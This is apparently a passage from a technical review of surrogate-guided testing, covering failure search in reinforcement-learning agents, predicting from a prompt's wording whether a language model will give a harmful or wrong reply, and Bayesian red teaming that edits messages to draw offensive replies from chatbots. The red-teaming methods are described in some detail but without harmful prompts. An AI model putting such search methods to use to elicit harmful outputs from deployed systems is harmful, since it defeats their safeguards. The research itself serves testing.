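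Jodat and colleagues use these tests to learn rules that describe whole regions of failing inputs. One rule for an autopilot predicts that the aircraft will miss its target altitude if the pilot keeps the nose pointed steeply down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. No aircraft could climb that way, so such failures don't reveal a fault in the autopilot. Jodat and colleagues call them "spurious failures", but the real system does fail, so they are not spurious counterexamples in the earlier sense.

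The rules averaged 83% accuracy, 72% precision and 88% recall (the share of real failures they identified). Discarding every test that matched a rule would therefore also discard some that pass. These experiments used conventional control models and a program that manages network traffic, so the accuracy may differ for a trained driving agent.

### Learning from the agent's own training

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error over thousands of episodes, each with a different starting configuration, and the training log records which episodes failed. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, fits its surrogate to this log, so it has thousands of labelled tests before it uses any of the query budget. Indago trains the surrogate only once, before the search, so it does not use online active learning.

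They tested three agents:

- Parking must steer a car into a given space without hitting parked cars. The 24 numbers give the target space, the occupied spaces, and the car's starting position and heading.
- Humanoid must keep a simulated robot upright for 300 time steps. The 47 numbers give the initial positions and speeds of its joints.
- Driving must follow a track without leaving the road. The 24 numbers describe 12 pieces of track.

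The surrogate is a small neural network that predicts the probability of failure. Indago leaves out the first 10% to 50% of the log, depending on the agent, because early episodes mostly show an agent that hasn't learned anything yet. It then searches with a genetic algorithm or by hill climbing, which repeatedly changes one configuration and keeps the best version. Both can start from failures in the log. To choose what to change, Indago computes which input number most affects the predicted probability.

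The next table gives the average number of failures among 100 proposed configurations. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) warned in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that random testing can miss an agent's failures entirely. The second method, which is theirs, draws many random configurations and runs the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
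|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of many random configurations | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing from logged failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm from logged failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failing configurations to check that the failures came from real weaknesses in the agents and not from impossible tasks. The agents learned to handle these configurations.

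They also trained agents in easier settings, which left only 17 usable failures in the Parking log and 13 in the Driving log. With so few, they tried a regressor that predicts how close the agent came to failing, such as the furthest the car strayed from the centre of the road. The regressor led to 12 failures per 100 tests on Humanoid and 10 on Driving, while the classifier led to 3 on each. On Parking, both led to 3. As with robustness, a graded score lets the surrogate learn from runs that passed. But this advantage may depend on the log. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used logs with more failures and found that a regressor predicted failures less accurately than a classifier for all three agents.

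### Accurate surrogates and useful ones

The search guided by Indago's surrogate found 42 failures in 100 tests, although the surrogate was a poor predictor by ordinary standards. On held-out parts of the Driving log, 25% of the failures it predicted were real, and it predicted 12% of the real failures.

In 2025, several students at Delft University of Technology tried to improve on Indago by replacing its surrogate. They kept its genetic algorithm and tested the Parking agent, running 50 searches of 50 tests with each new surrogate. Montero González (2025), in *Surrogate Reloaded*, used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Ramai (2025), in *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.

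| Surrogate | F1 | AUC | Failures per 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indago's network | 0.16 to 0.18 | 0.69 to 0.70 | 15.0 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.19 | 0.70 | 19.1 |
| XGBoost decision trees | 0.48 | 0.82 | 17.7 |

F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. AUC is the chance that a random failing configuration gets a higher predicted probability of failure than a random passing one. The Bayesian network found 27.8% more failures than Indago's network, though it did not score significantly higher on either measure. XGBoost was a far better classifier than both networks, but found only 18% more failures than Indago's.

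Higher precision doesn't seem to explain the Bayesian network's success. Montero González reports a significant gain in precision, from 0.110 to 0.191, but XGBoost's precision was 0.441 and it found slightly fewer failures. The 0.191 is also doubtful, because the thesis gives exactly the same figure and spread for F1. That is hard to reconcile with a recall of 0.306, so either the precision or the F1 is probably a copying error.

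How Montero González chose the network also matters. Ten versions each guided three trial searches, and the one that found the most failures was used in the full comparison. Indago's network had no such trial. Two of the versions had the same F1 and almost the same AUC, but one found 18.2 failures per search and the other 8.3. Some of that gap is noise, because two other versions found 16.8 and 10.0 even though they differed only in a setting that changed none of their classification scores.

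*Surrogate Reloaded* (Braszczyński, 2025) got the best result of the three theses, 25.8 failures per 50 tests. Its surrogate was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, which received the car park as a small grid. Braszczyński chose this network largely by how its error on unseen data changed during training, and argues that this predicts success in the search better than standard classification measures do.

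An example shows how the AUC can mislead. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidate configurations fail, and the tester can run 50.

- Surrogate A puts 50 of the failures at the top of its ranking and orders everything else at random. Its AUC is only about 0.63, but all 50 tests fail.
- Surrogate B puts all 200 failures somewhere in the top 2,000 but can't distinguish them from the 1,800 passes there. Its AUC is about 0.91, but only about five of the 50 tests fail.

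The AUC measures how well the surrogate ranks all configurations, but the tester runs only the highest-ranked ones. A genetic algorithm makes this mismatch worse because it creates new configurations that the surrogate scores higher than any in the log. The surrogate's mistakes on these new configurations can mislead the search, and tests on logged data would not reveal them.

Xu and colleagues' results show how much the search method can matter. On Parking, a radial basis function network had a higher AUC than Indago's type of network (0.72 versus 0.65). When each surrogate ranked a pool of random configurations, both found about two new failures in 50 tests. When each guided a genetic algorithm, Indago's type found 5.4 and the radial basis function network found 0.3. The genetic algorithm may have exploited errors in the radial basis function network, or it may have kept returning to failures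 already in the log, which Xu and colleagues don't count.

Even with a fixed surrogate, choosing the test with the highest predicted probability of failure doesn't always find the most failures. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extended Indago to search for tests that are both likely to fail and different from those already selected. On Parking, choosing the candidate with the highest predicted probability from the final population found 7 failures per search, while choosing one that balanced both aims found 10. On Driving, choosing the highest prediction found 36 failures per search, compared with 31 for the balanced choice.

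Xu and colleagues also report that the Delft group compared five surrogate types on all three agents in a May 2026 preprint, and that the best type depended on the agent. A tester with a new system therefore can't assume that the best surrogate for Parking will also be best there, and may do better to try two or three surrogates in short searches than to compare their AUCs.

### Predicting how a test unfolds

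Indago uses only each episode's configuration and result, although the log also records what the agent observed and did at every step. Xu and colleagues' DreamTest also learns from these step-by-step records. Its surrogate is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what happens next. Like the learned copies in the previous section, it imitates the system being tested, but it models the agent and its surroundings together.

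Given a configuration, the model imagines several episodes without running the simulator or the agent. At each step it predicts the agent's action, the new state, the chance that the episode ends there, and the chance that such an ending would be a failure. The score for one imagined episode is

*s* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> P(episode ends at step *t*) × P(failure, if it ends at step *t*).

Suppose an imagined episode has a 30% chance of ending at step 40, where the chance that the ending is a crash is 90%, and a 70% chance of ending at step 100, where that chance is 10%. Its score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. DreamTest averages the scores of all the imagined episodes.

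The next table shows the average number of new failures in 50 tests for each kind of surrogate, using its best search method and the average prediction of ten separately trained models.

| Surrogate | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best surrogate that uses only configurations | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The gain on Humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one new failure on Parking and Driving and at most four on Humanoid. The Driving figure is surprisingly low, because about 13% of the logged tracks still made the final agent fail. If new random tracks were equally hard, random testing would have found about six failures in 50 tests, and DreamTest's advantage would have been only twofold. The random tracks were probably easier than the logged ones.

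To check whether the imagined episodes helped, Xu and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on the world model's description of each configuration. On Driving, the surrogate's score for ranking failures first fell from 0.39 to 0.18, where random ranking would score about 0.12. On Humanoid, the score barely changed. This is probably because a robot's starting posture largely determines whether it will fall, while a car's failure depends on how it takes each bend.

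The imagined episodes don't have to be accurate in detail. On Driving, the imagined car sometimes continues past the point where the real one crashed. This makes the scores too low, but the ranking can still be right.

### Rare failures and unreliable labels

Surrogates helped find failures in all three learned agents, but the training logs caused problems that don't arise when testing the gearbox.

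Failures are rare in a log from a competent agent. About 2% of the configurations in the Parking log failed, so a surrogate that always predicts a pass is about 98% accurate but finds no failures. The usual remedies give failures more weight in training or repeat them in the data. Jodat and colleagues use SMOTE, which creates extra inputs by taking points on the lines between known failures, and then run the real system on these inputs to get the true scores. Montero González avoided SMOTE because it would label such points as failures without running the agent on them, and a car park halfway between two that cause failures may be easy.

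Labels in the log can also be out of date, because they come from earlier versions of the agent. Xu and colleagues reran logged configurations with the final agents. By their counts, about 60% of the recorded failures on Parking and Humanoid now passed, as did 38% on Driving. On Humanoid, however, 439 recorded failures became passes and 406 recorded passes became failures, so the overall failure rate hardly changed. An agent that had only improved would not show this pattern, so many of the changes were probably due to chance.

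The Humanoid and Driving simulators can give different results for the same configuration. Biagiola and Tonella therefore ran each proposed test on these two agents ten times and counted it as a failure only if more than half the runs failed. This makes the failure counts more reliable, but a starting posture that makes the robot fall in four of ten runs passes. Xu and colleagues ran each test once, which requires a tenth as many runs but leaves more noise in both the labels and the results.

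### Failures crowded into one region

A search that starts from logged failures may do little more than find them again. On Parking, rerunning the logged failures produced 31 failures, more than either of Indago's searches in the table above. This is an easy first test for anyone who has the log, but it can't reveal a failure that the developers haven't already seen. Rerunning also helped much less on the agents trained in easier settings, where it did no better than random testing on Parking and Humanoid.

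A more accurate surrogate can make the repetition worse. On Driving, DreamTest's genetic algorithm produced about 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 were exact copies of logged ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the surrogate located the dangerous region around a known track so precisely that the search never left it, while noisier predictions let other searches move away. When DreamTest ranked a pool of new random tracks, it found 12.2 new failures, compared with 3.8 using the genetic algorithm.

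New configurations can still lead to the same crash. Biagiola and Tonella grouped failures by the path the agent followed and measured how evenly the failures were spread across the groups, from 0% (all in one group) to 100%. On Driving, the genetic algorithm found almost four times as many failures as hill climbing, but its spread was 13%, compared with 87% for hill climbing. They prefer hill climbing for this reason.

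Bartlett and colleagues' two-aim search found fewer failures on Parking than Indago's genetic algorithm (10 against 14.5) but more distinct kinds (7 against 5). On Driving, it found 5.5 kinds against 3. On Humanoid, both methods typically found only one kind. The search can compare only starting configurations, because the agent's behavior isn't known until the simulator runs. Robots that start in quite different postures may still fall in the same way.

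## What a prompt's wording reveals about whether a model will fail

Surrogates found failures in trained driving agents partly because a few dozen numbers described each test. For a language model, a surrogate has to predict from the text of a prompt, before the model runs, whether the reply will fail. Researchers have tested such predictions for harmful replies and for wrong answers. The predictions usually beat chance, but they save far fewer runs than the best surrogates did on the gearbox.

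Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000<sup>50</sup> = 10<sup>250</sup> prompts of 50 tokens. The ten numbers that describe the gearbox input, each set to the nearest 1% of its range, allow only about 10<sup>20</sup> patterns. A search can cover only a tiny fraction of either set, so the difference in size matters less than the difference in how small changes affect the input. Moving one throttle position by 1% gives a slightly different drive. A 50-token prompt has about five million neighbours that differ from it by one token, and most of them are nonsense. The order of the vocabulary is also arbitrary, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 need not have similar meanings.

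### Three ways to make text searchable

The simplest way to find prompts that make a model fail is to search an existing pool. Every candidate is a prompt a person might plausibly send, and the surrogate can score the whole pool with little compute. But the pool leaves out any failure its writers didn't think of. If the pool is a well-known benchmark, developers may also have trained the model to handle those exact prompts, and it may still fail on new ones.

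Making small edits to the prompts in a pool adds some of the wordings it lacks. If a program can replace any one of a prompt's 50 tokens with any of 20 plausible alternatives, each prompt gains 1,000 neighbours, and a pool of 5,000 prompts grows to about five million. But each new prompt differs from an existing one by only one token. A failure that needs a different framing, such as a role-play or a request spread over several messages, may be dozens of edits away, with no sign along the way that the search is getting closer.

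An embedding lets testers measure the distance between prompts but doesn't produce any, so they combine it with a pool of prompts or with edits to existing ones. It also discards details, so two prompts that differ in one name or one "not" may get almost the same numbers. A surrogate that uses only those numbers will predict almost the same score for both. The embeddings in this section have up to 3,072 dimensions, far more than the 40 that caused trouble for Gaussian processes, although real prompts probably occupy only a small part of that space.

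### Close in meaning, different in outcome

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for the birth years of notable people. Mistral 7B correctly answered 1809 for Charles Darwin, "biologist from United Kingdom", but answered 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne, "writer from United Kingdom". The two prompts follow the same template and ask for the same kind of fact. The model probably got only one right because of how often each date appeared in its training data, and the wording gives only indirect clues about that.

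A small change to a harmful request can also change what counts as a failure. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "How can I get into my neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password?" If a tester changes "my neighbor's" to "my own", giving the same instructions would be helpful.

A model can refuse one wording of a request and answer another that means the same thing. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, in three wordings each. GPT-5.2 refused some wordings and answered others for 75 of the 300 requests, and two Claude models did so for 32 to 38. Each wording got only one reply, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Gondil also concludes that models are rarely ambiguous, because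 almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with three replies per request, the rate is normally 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so few requests could fall in that range however ambiguous the models were.

In Gondil's main experiment, each model predicted, in a separate conversation, whether it would refuse a request. The models were right 80% to 96% of the time overall, but only 56% to 79% of the time on requests that they refused in some wordings and answered in others. For those requests, always guessing whichever the model did more often would be right about 67% of the time. The predictions were therefore good mainly for requests that the model treated the same way in every wording. An outside classifier can predict some refusals without querying the model. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained one that predicted ChatGPT's refusals from the question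 with 76% accuracy.

### Hidden failures on AIRBench

These examples show that similar prompts can have different outcomes, but a surrogate only needs them to have similar outcomes more often than chance. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* tests this most directly, using all 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by risk categories from regulations and policies. The researchers sent each prompt to two small models five times, then 150 more times in a separate run.

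| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies in the 5-reply run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies in the 150-reply run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 replies | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 replies | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed all 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150-reply run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

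Five replies per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but they missed half of the prompts that could make Qwen fail and three quarters of those for Gemma. A prompt that makes a model fail 1% of the time will usually produce no failures in five replies, but has a 78% chance of producing at least one in 150.

The researchers then tried to predict these hidden failures. For each prompt, they computed a 1,024-number embedding and 35 simple text features, such as length, readability, negations and keywords. They trained XGBoost decision trees on the verdicts from the five-reply run and used them to rank the prompts that had passed all five. They did not use the 150-reply results to produce the ranking.

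They also made the test harder by grouping prompts with the same intent and scoring each prompt with a surrogate trained without any prompts from its group. The surrogate therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising a reworded version of a prompt that had already failed. The training prompts still came from the same benchmark and covered related risks, so this doesn't test the surrogate on a new subject.

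For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top tenth of the ranking (40.8%) failed in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had passed five times. The ratio of these two rates, the *lift*, was 2.54 (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of the 561 prompts in the top tenth failed, a lift of 1.87 (1.34 to 2.36). A perfect ranking would have reached a lift of about 6.2 for Qwen and 10 for Gemma. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth.

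Testing Qwen's top tenth took about 74,000 replies and exposed 201 failing prompts. A random selection tested with the same number of replies would have exposed about 79. The 28,470 replies already used in the first stage offset part of this gain.

The next table compares the lift in the top tenth for several ways of ranking the same prompts.

| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
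| Trees, benchmark's own categories only | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text features | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Share of the 20 nearest prompts that had failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Average similarity to the 5 nearest failed prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Trees, text features only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Trees, embedding only | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Trees, embedding and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Trees, all features | 2.50 | 2.06 |

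The two nearest-neighbour rankings involve almost no learning. They measure how close a new prompt is to the prompts that failed in the first run. They do nearly as well as the trees, which is good evidence that prompts with similar embeddings tend to fail together on this benchmark. Logistic regression did worse than the best trees given the same information, perhaps because the failures are in scattered clusters that a single weighted sum can't pick out.

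The other differences are less reliable. For Qwen, the best ranking found 201 failures and the five-neighbour one found 190, but the researchers didn't test whether such gaps were larger than chance would produce. Which features were useful also depended on the model. Simple text features worked nearly as well as anything else for Qwen but were almost useless for Gemma. Length helped for Gemma and hurt for Qwen.

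Judge error could account for some of the hidden failures. The judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 replies. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless prompt would have a 14% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 replies.

StrongREJECT, a second and much smaller benchmark, provides too little data to add much. When Qwen had no safety instructions, the top tenth of the ranking contained 3 of 21 hidden failures under one scoring method and 2 of 16 under another. Random selection would have found about two in each case.

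### Harmful requests and harmful replies

Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that trying the prompts that look most dangerous is a poor substitute for using a surrogate. They sent 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In their source datasets, 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 509 prompts (8.5%) drew a harmful reply from any of the models. Models are trained to refuse requests that look dangerous, so they often handle the blatant ones best.

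Off-the-shelf safety classifiers also did poorly at predicting harmful replies from the prompt alone. Of the five that Mishra and colleagues tried, four were right about 5% to 8% of the time when they predicted a harmful reply, and the fifth was right 38% of the time. About 3.6% of all replies were harmful, so most of these classifiers did little better than picking at random.

The classifiers improved a lot after training on the models' actual replies. Mishra and colleagues then tested the classifiers on new prompts with the replies hidden. Four of the five were right 46% to 49% of the time when they predicted harm, and they caught 59% to 67% of the harmful replies. The fifth, Llama Guard, had learned to rely on the reply and was nearly useless without it. Training on prompts alone might have worked better, but the researchers didn't try it.

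A precision of 48% is a lift of about 13, far better than the AIRBench results, but much of the difference comes from which prompts were tested. Nearly half of the test prompts were ordinary requests or harmless questions, and random testing wastes runs on those. Compared with random testing of the malicious prompts alone, the lift would be only seven or eight. The AIRBench ranking also covered only prompts that had already passed five times, which removes the failures that are easiest to predict. And Mishra and colleagues made sure that no prompt appeared in both the training and test sets, but didn't hold out whole groups of prompts with the same intent, so some test prompts may closely resemble training prompts.

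The prompt alone also isn't enough to predict which model will fail. Of the 509 prompts, 159 drew a harmful reply from exactly one of the seven models and only 18 drew one from all seven, so a surrogate needs some results from the model it is meant to predict.

If the prompt isn't enough to predict failure, a tester can generate the start of the reply. Most of the classifiers' remaining gain came early in the reply, and with the first 30% they reached about 85% to 95% of the score they got with all of it. A search could therefore abandon a run that is clearly turning into a refusal. However, Mishra and colleagues measured the scores only at fixed points in finished replies and didn't test a system that stops runs early.

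### Predicting wrong answers

Researchers have done more work on predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly, and they call the surrogate an *assessor*. The failures are wrong answers rather than harmful replies, but the surrogate still predicts failure from the prompt, and most verdicts are easier to check because there is a reference answer.

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained 12 assessors for each of 41 language models, using the models' results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning text into numbers with one of three kinds of classifier. Most of the 492 model-assessor pairs had an AUC close to 0.5 (chance), and the best were near 0.7. Performance was even lower on a different benchmark. None of the four ways of representing text was consistently best.

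Accuracy can hide such weak results. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B reached 78.2% on the same task, which they take as evidence that a model has no special insight into its own errors. But Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been just as accurate.

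Some assessors do well on questions like those in their training data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained assessors on embeddings of trivia questions and tested them on several other question sets. They also tried a *probe*, which reads the model's internal activations after the model has processed the question but before it starts to answer. The next table gives the range of AUCs across six models.

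| Test questions | Assessor using embeddings | Probe of the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Maths word problems | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The assessors were slightly better than the probe on trivia for most models, but much less accurate on other subjects. On arithmetic, some tended to rate the questions a model got wrong as more likely to be answered correctly than the ones it got right. They had probably learned which trivia topics are hard, which doesn't help predict mistakes in arithmetic. The probe's accuracy fell less, except on word problems, where a model's success depends on several steps of reasoning that it hasn't yet carried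 out when the probe makes its prediction.

A probe needs access to the model's activations and a partial run of the model for every prompt, so it isn't a black-box method. A developer testing its own model has that access, and reading a question usually takes much less computation than writing a long answer. The probe worked well with about 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it matched the results from the full set of more than 48,000.

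### A change of task or a change of model

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box method that holds up better when the task changes. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science it requires, using written descriptions of each level. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. The surrogate predicts success from these 19 numbers alone.

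They compared it with two other predictors on 16,108 questions and 15 models. One used the average of standard numerical representations of the words in the question. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to predict the outcome from the question. The table shows the average AUC, weighted toward the stronger models.

| Surrogate's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
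|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full question, read by a trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three look similar on familiar tasks, so a tester who checks a surrogate only on held-out questions from the same collection won't see the difference. The word averages are an old, crude embedding, so the fall to 0.48 may exaggerate how badly a modern one would do. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also saw large drops with a much newer embedding.

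Training a surrogate on the ratings took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while training the Llama surrogate took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. A language model has to read every question to produce the ratings, but the tester can reuse them for each new system. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales for ability and suggest that others add scales for safety. Nobody knows yet whether ratings such as "how plausible is the innocent reading of this request?" would predict harmful replies equally well.

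Applying a surrogate to a different model seems to hurt its predictions less. Xiao and colleagues trained one surrogate on the records of eight models and tested it on two others. It predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini's answers better than a surrogate trained on Phi-3-mini itself (an AUC of 0.876 against 0.853), and it matched the surrogate trained on Qwen3-32B for that model. However, these surrogates were given the answers, and much of their performance came from judging whether an answer was right. When surrogates were given only the question, training on the records of several models instead of one raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

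The same surrogate, trained on exam questions from MMLU, ranked answers to trivia questions as well as one trained on trivia. Its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average, but Xiao and colleagues corrected most of this error using 5% of the trivia data. Such errors matter when a tester wants to estimate how many of the next 20 tests will find failures, but not when the tester only needs to rank candidates.

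### How much lift to expect

The AUCs for wrong answers and the lifts for harmful replies are easier to compare on one scale. If the surrogate's scores for failing and passing prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and 16% of the prompts fail (as in the AIRBench test of Qwen), an AUC corresponds to the following lift in the top tenth.

| AUC | Lift in the top tenth |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 |
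| 0.60 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 |
| 0.84 | 3.9 |

This is a rough guide, because surrogates with the same AUC can differ a lot at the top of their rankings. It suggests that the best PredictaBoard assessors, with an AUC of about 0.7, would give a lift close to the 2.54 on AIRBench. For a pool of prompts on related subjects, it is reasonable to expect a lift of two to three, and four would be very good. On an unfamiliar kind of task, a surrogate that uses only embeddings may give a lift of 1.5 or none at all. Higher lifts, such as the 13 from Mishra and colleagues' data, usually mean the pool contains many prompts that were never likely to fail.

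Part-X saved far more on the gearbox's speed limit, at least a factor of 40 compared with random testing. Part of that gap comes from how common the failures are, because no method can have a lift above 6.2 if 16% of prompts fail. Part-X also refitted its surrogate as it went, while the AIRBench researchers ranked all the prompts once and didn't update the ranking with new results.

The best features depend on how much the prompts being searched will differ from the predictor's training data. Within one pool of prompts, closeness to prompts that have already failed provides most of the predictive information, and a nearest-neighbour lookup is a sensible first choice because it has almost nothing to tune. For wrong answers on new tasks, ratings of what the question demands predict best, and as few as six of Zhou and colleagues' 19 ratings did about as well as the full set. How malicious a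 prompt looks predicts failure poorly by itself.

Most of these surrogates learned from far more data than a tester could collect from an expensive system. Xiao and colleagues used about 10,000 graded answers per model, and the AIRBench surrogates used about 23,000 verdicts. The number of failures may matter more than the total number of examples. Only 84 prompts made Gemma fail in the first run, and that was enough for a lift of 1.87. But at Gemma's failure rate of 0.63%, a tester who picks prompts at random would need about 160 replies, on average, to see one failure.

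## Guided search over prompts

Unlike the one-off AIRBench ranking, a full surrogate-guided search keeps updating its surrogate with new results, and it can edit prompts or write new ones as well as choose among existing ones. Two systems, Bayesian red teaming (2023) and ProEval (Google DeepMind, April 2026), search this way for failures in language models. (*Red teaming* means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system misbehave.) In most of their experiments, both found several times as many failures as random testing. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the surrogate, because both systems also had information or tools that random testing lacked.

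### Bayesian red teaming

Lee and colleagues looked for messages that draw offensive replies from BlenderBot-3B, using five pools of messages. Language models wrote two of the pools, and two came from datasets of ordinary conversation. The fifth, Bot Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), came from people trying to provoke a chatbot. A classifier scored each message and its reply together on a scale from −1 to 1, and a score above zero counted as a failure.

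The surrogate is a Gaussian process over sentence embeddings. It has a separate length scale for each embedding dimension, so it can give little weight to dimensions that don't affect the score. The search starts with random messages and then chooses new ones by expected improvement, with two changes.

One is a penalty on candidates that would make the set of failures found so far more repetitive. The penalty uses *Self-BLEU*, which measures roughly what share of each text's words and word pairs also appear in the other texts in a set. The search gives the penalty more weight when the failures' Self-BLEU rises above a chosen limit, and less when it is well below that limit.

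The other change is to cap the best score so far at zero. Under ordinary expected improvement, one extremely offensive reply would set a best score that few messages could beat, and the search would skip messages likely to cause milder failures. The cap makes every further failure count as an improvement.

The search sends messages in batches of ten. The ten candidates with the highest expected improvement would often be near-copies, so the method takes the best 200, starts the batch with the top one, and repeatedly adds the candidate that makes the determinant of the batch's covariance matrix largest. For two messages with equal variances, this determinant is proportional to one minus the squared correlation, which is 0.96 for a correlation of 0.2 and 0.10 for a correlation of 0.95. Two messages with nearly the same predicted behaviour therefore rarely enter the same batch. To keep the computation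 fast, the method fits the Gaussian process to at most 1,000 past results that are far apart.

A second version of the method can also replace words in a message with substitutes that a language model suggests. Scoring every edit of every message in the pool would take too long, so the search uses two Gaussian processes to predict scores. The *selector* predicts the highest score that any edited version of a message could reach, and the search uses it to choose a message. The *editor* predicts the score of each edited version of that message, and the search sends only the version with the highest predicted score to the chatbot.

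The next table shows the share of 20,000 queries that drew an offensive reply. "Most offensive first" applies the classifier to the messages alone and sends the 20,000 with the highest scores, with no learning involved. In the column after it, the surrogate receives this same score as an extra input.

| Pool | Random | Surrogate | Most offensive first | Surrogate with offensiveness | Surrogate with edits |
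|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% | 39.1% |
| Questions written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% | 70.8% |
| ConvAI2 conversations | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 44.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 41.3% |
| BAD | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 65.2% |

### How much the surrogate contributed

The surrogate found 2 to 13 times as many failures as random testing in the same pool, but the simple ranking beat the plain surrogate on three of the five pools. Adding the surrogate to the ranking raised the number of failures by about 60% on the Bloom questions and about a quarter on the OPT questions, but by almost nothing on ConvAI2 and BAD.

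Some of these gains are small because the pools contain few failures. ConvAI2 has 116,000 messages, and at a failure rate of 1.1%, only about 1,300 of them cause failures. A perfect search would therefore have succeeded on only about 6.4% of its 20,000 queries, and the surrogate reached 4.3%. The OPT pool has half a million messages, about 21,000 of which cause failures. A perfect search could have succeeded on almost every query there, so the plain surrogate's 11.4% is a poor result.

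Editing gets around this limit, and it produced the paper's best-known result. On the Bloom questions, the edited messages succeeded 39.1% of the time, against 12.0% for the best competing generation method, a language model trained on messages that had caused failures. The comparison favours that method, because it also had the chatbot's replies to all million messages in the pool, which did not count towards its 20,000 queries. On BAD the gap was much smaller (65.2% against 52.6%). But none of the methods compared edits messages without a surrogate. If random edits, or edits that make a message ruder, would do nearly as well, then most of the gain comes from editing rather than from the surrogate.

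Because the classifier reads the message and the reply together, a ruder message might raise the score even if the reply hardly changes. Lee and colleagues also ran a harder test that allowed only messages the classifier rated inoffensive, whether edited or not. The success rate of their best version fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on the Bloom questions and from 45.0% to 21.2% on ConvAI2. That version still beat the other methods, but more than half of its success had depended on offensive messages.

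The clearest evidence for the surrogate comes from an experiment on GPT-3 in which the judge scored only the model's text, not the prompt. Choosing the most toxic prompts had a success rate of 24.0%, worse than the 34.1% for random testing. The surrogate reached 50.6%, and 59.1% when it also had the prompt's toxicity as an input, so it had learned something about which prompts cause failures beyond their toxicity.

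### Fewer failures to learn from

BlenderBot-3B dates from before developers routinely trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Lee and colleagues also tested two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, using 5,000 queries from the BAD pool for each. Randomly chosen messages drew offensive replies 35.5% of the time from Marv, a deliberately sarcastic character, and 10.7% of the time from a friendlier character. Choosing messages with the surrogate raised these rates to 76.3% and 40.4%.

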